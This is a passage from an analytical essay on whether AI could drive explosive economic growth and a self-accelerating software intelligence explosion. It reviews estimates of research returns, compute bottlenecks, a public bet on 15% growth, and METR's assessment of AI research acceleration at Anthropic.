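The assumption about cyber incidents matters more now that AI is better at finding security flaws. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that large technology companies using Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Defenders also benefit from finding flaws if they can fix them before anyone attacks.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports estimates from a small group of experts. If AI able to build self-spreading malware became widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. Damage of $50 billion is less than 0.2% of US GDP, too little to turn 10% growth into 5%. To slow growth that much, an attack would have to disable the banking system or the power grid for months,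 or frighten firms out of using AI. A median from a few experts is weak evidence about disasters of that size.

### Faster research and what GDP leaves out

A technology can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow faster for long. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example: productivity growth rose while light bulbs spread and fell back once everyone had them. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many other inventions and the microscope because it improved research itself. Lasting double-digit growth would require AI to improve research enormously.

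Moll and Imas doubt this will happen quickly enough, even though they take OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that the capabilities explosion has started. A proof, unlike a new battery, needs no experiments, factory or customers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a similar distinction and predicts an intelligence explosion with much slower GDP growth than Davidson does. The main reply is Davidson and colleagues' network model, which has a 13% threshold, but the baseline behind that figure leaves out weak links.

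Even if AI improves people's lives quickly, GDP may miss some of the gain. When a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor, a family may learn more while measured spending falls. A cure that costs less than the treatment it replaces could have the same effect. Coyle and Poquiz expect signs of AI's transformation to be hard to see in current statistics, and recommend measuring tasks and outcomes in more detail. This measurement problem makes single-digit GDP growth more likely, but it also makes such growth weaker evidence that AI has changed little. Growth of 5% a year could accompany changes in health, science or military power that seem much larger to the people living through them.

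### Agents and tools in RAND's simulation

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can also copy itself and entirely replace workers and researchers. Sytsma ran the model many times for the period 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain inputs.

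Agent World grew by 4 to 6% a year on average, 3.8 points faster than Tool World, which grew only 0.2 points faster than the baseline without new AI. Subtracting both gaps from Agent World's rate leaves a baseline of at most about 2% a year, in line with past US growth. The 4 to 6% is therefore total growth, which includes the baseline.

Results varied widely around these averages. The median gap was only 2.6 points. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World about twice as large as Tool World after twenty years, but Sytsma reports average ratios between three and nearly four because Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. Where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the gap reached 25 points or more by 2045. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

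The results depended most on how much computing power an agent needs and how much the economy invests in it. Agent World's average is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, but for different reasons. Sytsma assumed that companies deploy safe agents without major transition costs or policy limits, and still got modest growth in a typical run. Moll and Imas expect modest growth because they doubt that deployment will go so smoothly.

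### A bet on 15% growth by 2033

Moll has put money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed to on 15 and 16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The bet consists of three pairs, all at odds of 4 to 1.

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
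|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The comparison is with the highest GDP per person in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems. The parties adjust the stakes for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

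At these odds, both sides would break even on average if fast growth had a 20% chance. That is only a rough guide to what they believe. If the economy grew by 15% in a year, the winners might already be much richer and have less use for the money, which would be a reason to ask for better odds. Moll could also win the bet even if the essay's main claim was badly wrong, for example if growth ran at 12% a year until 2033.

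Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but treated the disagreement as genuine. In November, EconoTimes relayed the economist Arnold Kling's account, in which Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's. Both sums are double Moll's in the August terms, which would fit a second bet at the same odds.

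## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The four positions first disagree about whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up its own progress. In Davidson and colleagues' network model, acceleration comes soonest when AI does all the software research. Moll and Imas doubt that automated research would improve technology that quickly, and Benjamin Jones expects the research tasks that machines can't do to hold back the rest.

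The narrowest version of the question, which leaves out the wider economy, is whether a company's progress could keep accelerating if only its software improved, while its stock of chips and number of human researchers stayed fixed. Such acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion.

### A fixed stock of chips

The research equation from the first section also works for AI software:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

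Here A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a unit of computation. Once AI does all the research, the workforce L is the number of AI researchers that the company's chips can run. With a fixed amount of computing power C, that number is L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this and dividing by A gives

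growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

On the right-hand side, only A changes over time, so progress accelerates under the same condition as before, λ > β or r > 1. More chips make progress faster from the start but don't affect whether it accelerates.

By the definition of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the research workforce, which doubles the pace of research when λ is 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, which is a little less than the workforce has grown. At r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much, which is more than the workforce has grown. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months.

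| Doubling | AI workforce | Research needed, r = 1.2 | Months | Research needed, r = 0.8 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 1.78 | 5.3 | 2.38 | 7.1 |
| Third | 4 | 3.17 | 4.8 | 5.66 | 8.5 |

Software becomes eight times as efficient after 16 months in the accelerating case and 22 months in the slowing one. The tenth doubling takes about two months in the first case and 28 in the second. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in the equation after four and a half years. But the cases are less than two months apart after the first two doublings, so a company could be well into an acceleration or a slowdown before it could tell which from its own records.

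Software progress can also be very fast at first even if it then slows down. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson guess that software could at first double every month or two, because a developer whose AI could do all AI research might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly as fast as AI improves today with growing hardware budgets, but it would happen when AI systems could already do all AI research.

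### Estimating r from vision, chess and logic puzzles

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research. Eth and Davidson estimated it from human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, giving an estimate of about 4 for r. They warned that this figure should be taken "with an especially large grain of salt".

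The other estimates came from Epoch AI, which used more careful statistics on particular kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant of these, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers in the field, which ignores any change in how good they were. It also measured how efficiently systems could be trained, while the equation above depends on how efficiently a trained system runs.

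Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Counting other gains, such as tools built around a finished model, might double r, because these gains multiply with better training methods. Counting AI's entirely new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. These adjustments raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and researchers may have needed the extra computing to find better algorithms. Allowing for fixed hardware lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

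So the final range extends as far below 1 as above it, and the adjustments are about as large as anything in the data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, similarly estimated that r is around 1 or slightly higher, and they gave a 50% chance that software progress alone would keep accelerating if people did nothing to slow it. They also pointed out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits, so any acceleration is part of an S-shaped curve.

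Later estimates are somewhat higher. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. The estimates are still very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's range for image recognition runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and only their range for language models lies entirely above 1.

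### A loop with more than one step

AI does not do all the research yet, so a condition for full automation doesn't show how strong the feedback is today. Tom Cunningham, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, and eight other economists tried to measure its current strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026.

Economic models treat AI progress as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.3% faster, the strength of the loop is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

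Diminishing returns counteract the loop, so progress accelerates only if the loop's strength exceeds β. A strength of 0.6 would be enough if β were 0.5 but not if it were 0.8. When AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to A, the loop's strength is λ, and the condition is again λ > β.

Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step can stop the process. For example, if AI can write code but can't judge which ideas are worth testing, further gains in coding ability will soon speed up research very little, and the second elasticity will shrink. A shortage of computing power or data could have the same effect.

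Cunningham and his co-authors also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI research needs only the narrow ones to speed itself up. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI cheaper, solving mathematical problems and scoring well on tests, while its ability to run a hospital ward or a building project improved much more slowly. A software intelligence explosion confined to narrow capabilities might add little to GDP. But narrow progress could also quickly become broad if an AI system built to do well on tests discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

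Some accelerations would be short, though at first they would look just like lasting ones. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI research improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then stop until AI could improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

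### Nine percent against a threshold of fifteen

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and his co-authors wrote the condition as

returns to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms had roughly tripled each year, and so had research staff and the computing power for experiments. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling training computing power had added about 4.5 points in the past, and they assumed that making algorithms twice as efficient would do the same. Because the calculation uses continuous growth rates, the third term is 4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 6.5.

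The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Progress would keep speeding itself up if each extra point of capability made research more than about 15% more productive. A point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic had recently reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a tenfold gain.

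The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. The co-authors think the engineers overestimated their gains, and human work is only one input to research, alongside computing power for experiments. But the 9% is an average, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. According to one estimate that the paper cites, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research inputs still tripled, returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%. The calculation supports the view that the feedback is getting stronger, but it is too rough to show that the loop is still below the threshold.

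### More tasks and cheaper work

All these estimates treat a thousand weak researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one, which may not be true. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did for the whole economy. AI can do some of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and the tasks are complements. AI can improve in two ways. Its capability, the share f of research tasks it can do, rises when it becomes able to do a new one. Its efficiency rises when a unit of computing power produces more on the tasks it can already do.

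Efficiency alone runs into weak links. However cheap the automated tasks become, research output can't exceed

L·(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. This is the same kind of ceiling that limited output in the task model of the first section.

In this model, AI research cannot keep speeding itself up through greater capability alone. When AI learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power and the AI workforce does not grow. Efficiency gains expand that workforce, as population growth did in older growth models, where a fixed number of researchers could not keep technology growing at a steady rate.

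Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns. For one, the returns are the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research. For the other, they are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Each number has to exceed 1, however high the other is.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth and got 1.33 doublings a year. Staff at the leading AI companies doubled 1.24 times a year, which puts the returns at 1.07. That result is sensitive to which estimates and inputs are included. One of the four estimates, based on rebuilding older AI systems with and without particular innovations, gives a rate about a tenth of the others. Without it, the returns rise to about 1.26. If research effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, they fall to 0.80. These two values nearly match the two cases in the first table of this section.

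### How METR's time horizons enter

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks and who can do them. Tadepalli inferred it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals to do software and research tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, which is 2.8 doublings a year.

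How much a longer horizon raises the automation share depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli took 96 METR tasks with measured human times and fitted a curve to those that took more than four hours. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. If AI could do half of all research work today, it could do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two.

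The remaining steps are arithmetic:

1. About 46% of the growth in horizons came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. With fixed chips the horizon would double 1.28 times a year.
2. The share of tasks left to people would then halve about 1.7 times a year.
3. With σ at 0.61, that makes the ceiling on research double 4.3 times a year.
4. Dividing by the 1.24 doublings of research staff gives capability returns of about 3.45.

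These numbers rest on little data. Only 15 of the tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If the curve is fitted to all tasks over one hour, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ at zero, so that no task can make up for any other, has a similar effect on the returns. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

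Tadepalli varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations.

| | Estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that accelerated when the inputs covered the range of published evidence, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not a forecast. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing everything else. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

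This is compatible with the finding that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and his co-authors asked whether one more point of capability helps research enough today, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asked where the trends lead once machines do nearly all of it.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that people will always do some tasks. If AI became far better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on a single task.

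### What METR found at Anthropic

All of these estimates rely on outside data, and most of it is from before AI did much research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR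 suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

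If the doubling is real, software research has sped up by more than a factor of two. Suppose software used to provide about half of all progress, and growth in computing power provided the other half. If computing power still contributes the same amount, software has to be improving almost three times as fast as before for total progress to rise 1.9-fold, which would be a large change within a year.

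It still isn't evidence that r exceeds 1. Anthropic's chips and staff kept growing throughout, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without such growth. A company that adopts good coding agents may also speed up once and then stay at that speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new generation of AI adds enough speed to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the measurements so far don't show whether it does.

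Readers outside Anthropic can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the disagreement.

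The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest research pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it.

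### Surveys, agents and research taste

Before METR's visit, most evidence from laboratories came from asking staff how much AI helped them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and value. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that go quickly but would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, a researcher who makes forty charts in the time four used to take has not produced ten times as much value.

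Companies have since begun to count the work AI finishes. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is close to what Tadepalli means by capability. However, Anthropic published only totals, not the list of tasks or how it rated them.

Cunningham and his co-authors looked at tests of research skill in reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with recent models. AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it often failed at complex debugging.

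Newer models have not fully closed that gap. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This matters for the economic models above because a research process that needs both kinds of work moves at the speed of the slower one.

The amount of computing power used to run AI for research is another sign of how much research AI does. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth is hard to interpret without knowing the share itself. Cunningham and his co-authors found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research, and guessed that this spending was still small compared with the cost of staff and experiments.

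Research also depends on judgement about what to try next. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat the researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

That result weakens the common objection that AI can execute ideas but lacks the judgement to pick good ones. Better judgement could also let laboratories do more research with a fixed supply of chips, because they would waste fewer experiments. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which problems a laboratory should work on for the next year.

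### The measurement that would settle it

None of these studies measured whether progress kept getting faster with chips and staff held fixed. METR measured total progress while both were growing. The surveys and task counts measured how much work AI does, and the tests measured particular skills.

A company could come much closer by giving similar teams the same number of people and the same computing power, but letting some use its newest model and others an older one. It would then record how far each team cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score. Dividing the difference between the teams' results by the difference in capability between the models would give the number that Cunningham and his co-authors could only guess was 9%. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether that number is rising towards the threshold. They suggest a similar trial, though such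 trials are expensive. Asking research managers what they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips would be cheaper but provide weaker evidence.

The threshold also needs to be measured. The most valuable number for this is how fast efficiency on fixed tasks improves in the newest models, compared with the growth in all research inputs. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten. Laboratories could narrow this range considerably, without revealing their methods, by reporting yearly growth rates and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because companies use the most important AI systems internally before anyone outside can see them.

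## What could slow or stop an acceleration in AI research

The condition r > 1 treats AI researchers as the only thing software research needs. They also need computing power to test their ideas and time to build each new system, and software will eventually have little room left to improve. Any of these limits could stop an acceleration that the returns to research would otherwise sustain.

### More researchers on the same chips

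Researchers can rarely tell by thought alone whether an idea for a better AI system will work. They have to train a model with the idea and compare it with one trained without it, which takes computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

How much this would matter depends on σ, here between researchers and computing power. Research effort can take the same form as output in the first section:

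F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is now the computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, γ is the weight on computing power, and ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if K stays fixed and γ is one-half.

| Researchers | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
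| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7, from US manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end. At that value, even an unlimited number of researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold, and progress would then slow as further improvements got harder to find.

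Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)·r has to exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that research gets easier as software improves.

If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ were below 1, research could still accelerate somewhat, but it would stop accelerating as it approached the ceiling.

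Even if σ is exactly 1, r may be too low to sustain an acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put γ at about two-thirds, because they guess that roughly that share of research spending at AI laboratories goes to computing power. With that value of γ, r has to exceed 3, but their central estimates of r for AI research are all below 2.

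The ceilings in the table also depend on γ. Raising γ from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose to use per researcher between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more of it per researcher. If the relative price halves, computing power per researcher should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2.

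The headcounts came from a business database, the wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental prices. These data gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power of 2.58. On that estimate, AI companies can easily replace computing power with researchers, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop an explosion.

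But raw computing power may be the wrong measure, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the largest models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted near-frontier experiments, meaning research computing power divided by the amount the company used to train its models. They estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

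The two versions give different results because of how prices changed. Over the decade, the companies' spending shifted from wages towards computing power. A unit of computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, so it looks as if companies replaced researchers with something cheap. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so much, so the same shift also looks as if companies were paying more and more for something they could not do without.

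The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they set it at one-third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The first estimate is doubtful because adding training computing power to the regression lowered σ by more than 2.5, when it should have left σ unchanged if raw computing power were the right input. The sample also has only 27 observations, and the headcounts include people who do no research.

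### Davidson's reply and the experiments that could test it

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate the bottleneck. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could multiply AI labour by many thousands. They are also based only on the number of workers, not their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times.

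When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the largest models improve too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, as the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

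AI researchers might also learn to predict how large models will behave from very small experiments, stop failing runs early and design better tests. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check.

Based on conversations with AI researchers about what an unlimited number of researchers could do, Davidson concludes that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he argues, computing power would hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion. In the table, though, research with a thousand times as many researchers is three times slower when σ is 0.83 than when it is 1. Despite the bottleneck, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on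 fixed hardware.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and they call for experiments. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each researcher improves an algorithm, which would measure the bottleneck directly. Another would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test how many still work in larger ones. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely. The most important tests need a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

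### How long each round takes

Ho and Whitfill point out another weakness of the standard research equation. It sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, which implies that enough researchers could make years of progress in minutes. But experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in August 2026, examines how the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, affects an intelligence explosion. An equation such as dA/dt = A^p leaves out this time because, in such an equation, each improvement immediately starts to help with the next.

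If p = 2 and A starts at 1, the equation makes A infinite after one unit of time. If A instead improves in steps, one per unit of time, and each step adds A² to A, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps have happened by then and each added a finite amount. No growth rule can produce a singularity if the time between steps is fixed or can't fall below some positive minimum.

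A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers do the research on faster computers, each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If the rounds instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first million would take about 14 years, and the total would keep growing without limit. If the generation time falls fast enough, even small and shrinking improvements produce a singularity, as long as they add up to unlimited growth.

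Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without a singularity even in a continuous equation. His example is

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate of A is log A, which rises as A does, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2.7 and time is measured in years, A reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. It never becomes infinite. This growth rate might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as A grew, in proportion to log A.

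A company's growth figures therefore can't show whether it is heading for a singularity. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could be the start of a singularity, or the rate could keep rising by 10 percentage points a month indefinitely without reaching one.

Based on this argument, Ord thinks a likely course for an explosion is that progress speeds up as AI shortens each round, continues at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches its limits. Even the steady phase could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

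### Retraining from scratch

Training is the step most likely to keep rounds of improvement long. Developers can change the tools around a finished model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Larger improvements often need a new model, and a training run can take months.

Eth and Davidson suggested in a 2025 paper for Forethought that AI could shorten training runs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or split the gain between a shorter run and a better model.

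Suppose two companies start with three-month training runs, and each run makes software twice as efficient. The first company keeps its runs at three months and puts the whole gain into better models. The second splits the gain evenly between better models and shorter runs, so each run is about 30% shorter than the last until runs reach a minimum of two weeks. After that, it also puts the whole gain into better models.

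| | Three-month runs | Shrinking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished after 9 months | 3 | 6 |
| Growth in effective training compute | 8-fold | about 10-fold |
| Runs finished after 12 months | 4 | 12 |
| Growth in effective training compute | 16-fold | about 630-fold |

The second company is behind for most of the first nine months, then quickly pulls ahead. In this example, retraining delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. Once the runs reach two weeks, however, growth settles at a constant rate, as in Ord's steady phase. The example assumes that each run produces a full doubling, even when researchers have only two weeks to find it. If they found smaller improvements in that time, shorter runs would help much less.

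### More AI researchers or smarter ones

In most of these models, doubling A means having twice as many AI researchers, each as intelligent as before. Ord therefore thinks "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a better name for what they describe. He treats the result as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mix of efficiency and intelligence research.

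Ho and Whitfill are less sure that the models are too cautious because they leave out intelligence. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise r. For example, a million copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would be of little use in a laboratory. But if intelligence is the output that matters, r could be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

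Intelligence is hard to measure because the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in strength. Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI system completed every task of the kind METR tests, however long, with perfect reliability. That system could still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

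### How much progress would fit into a year

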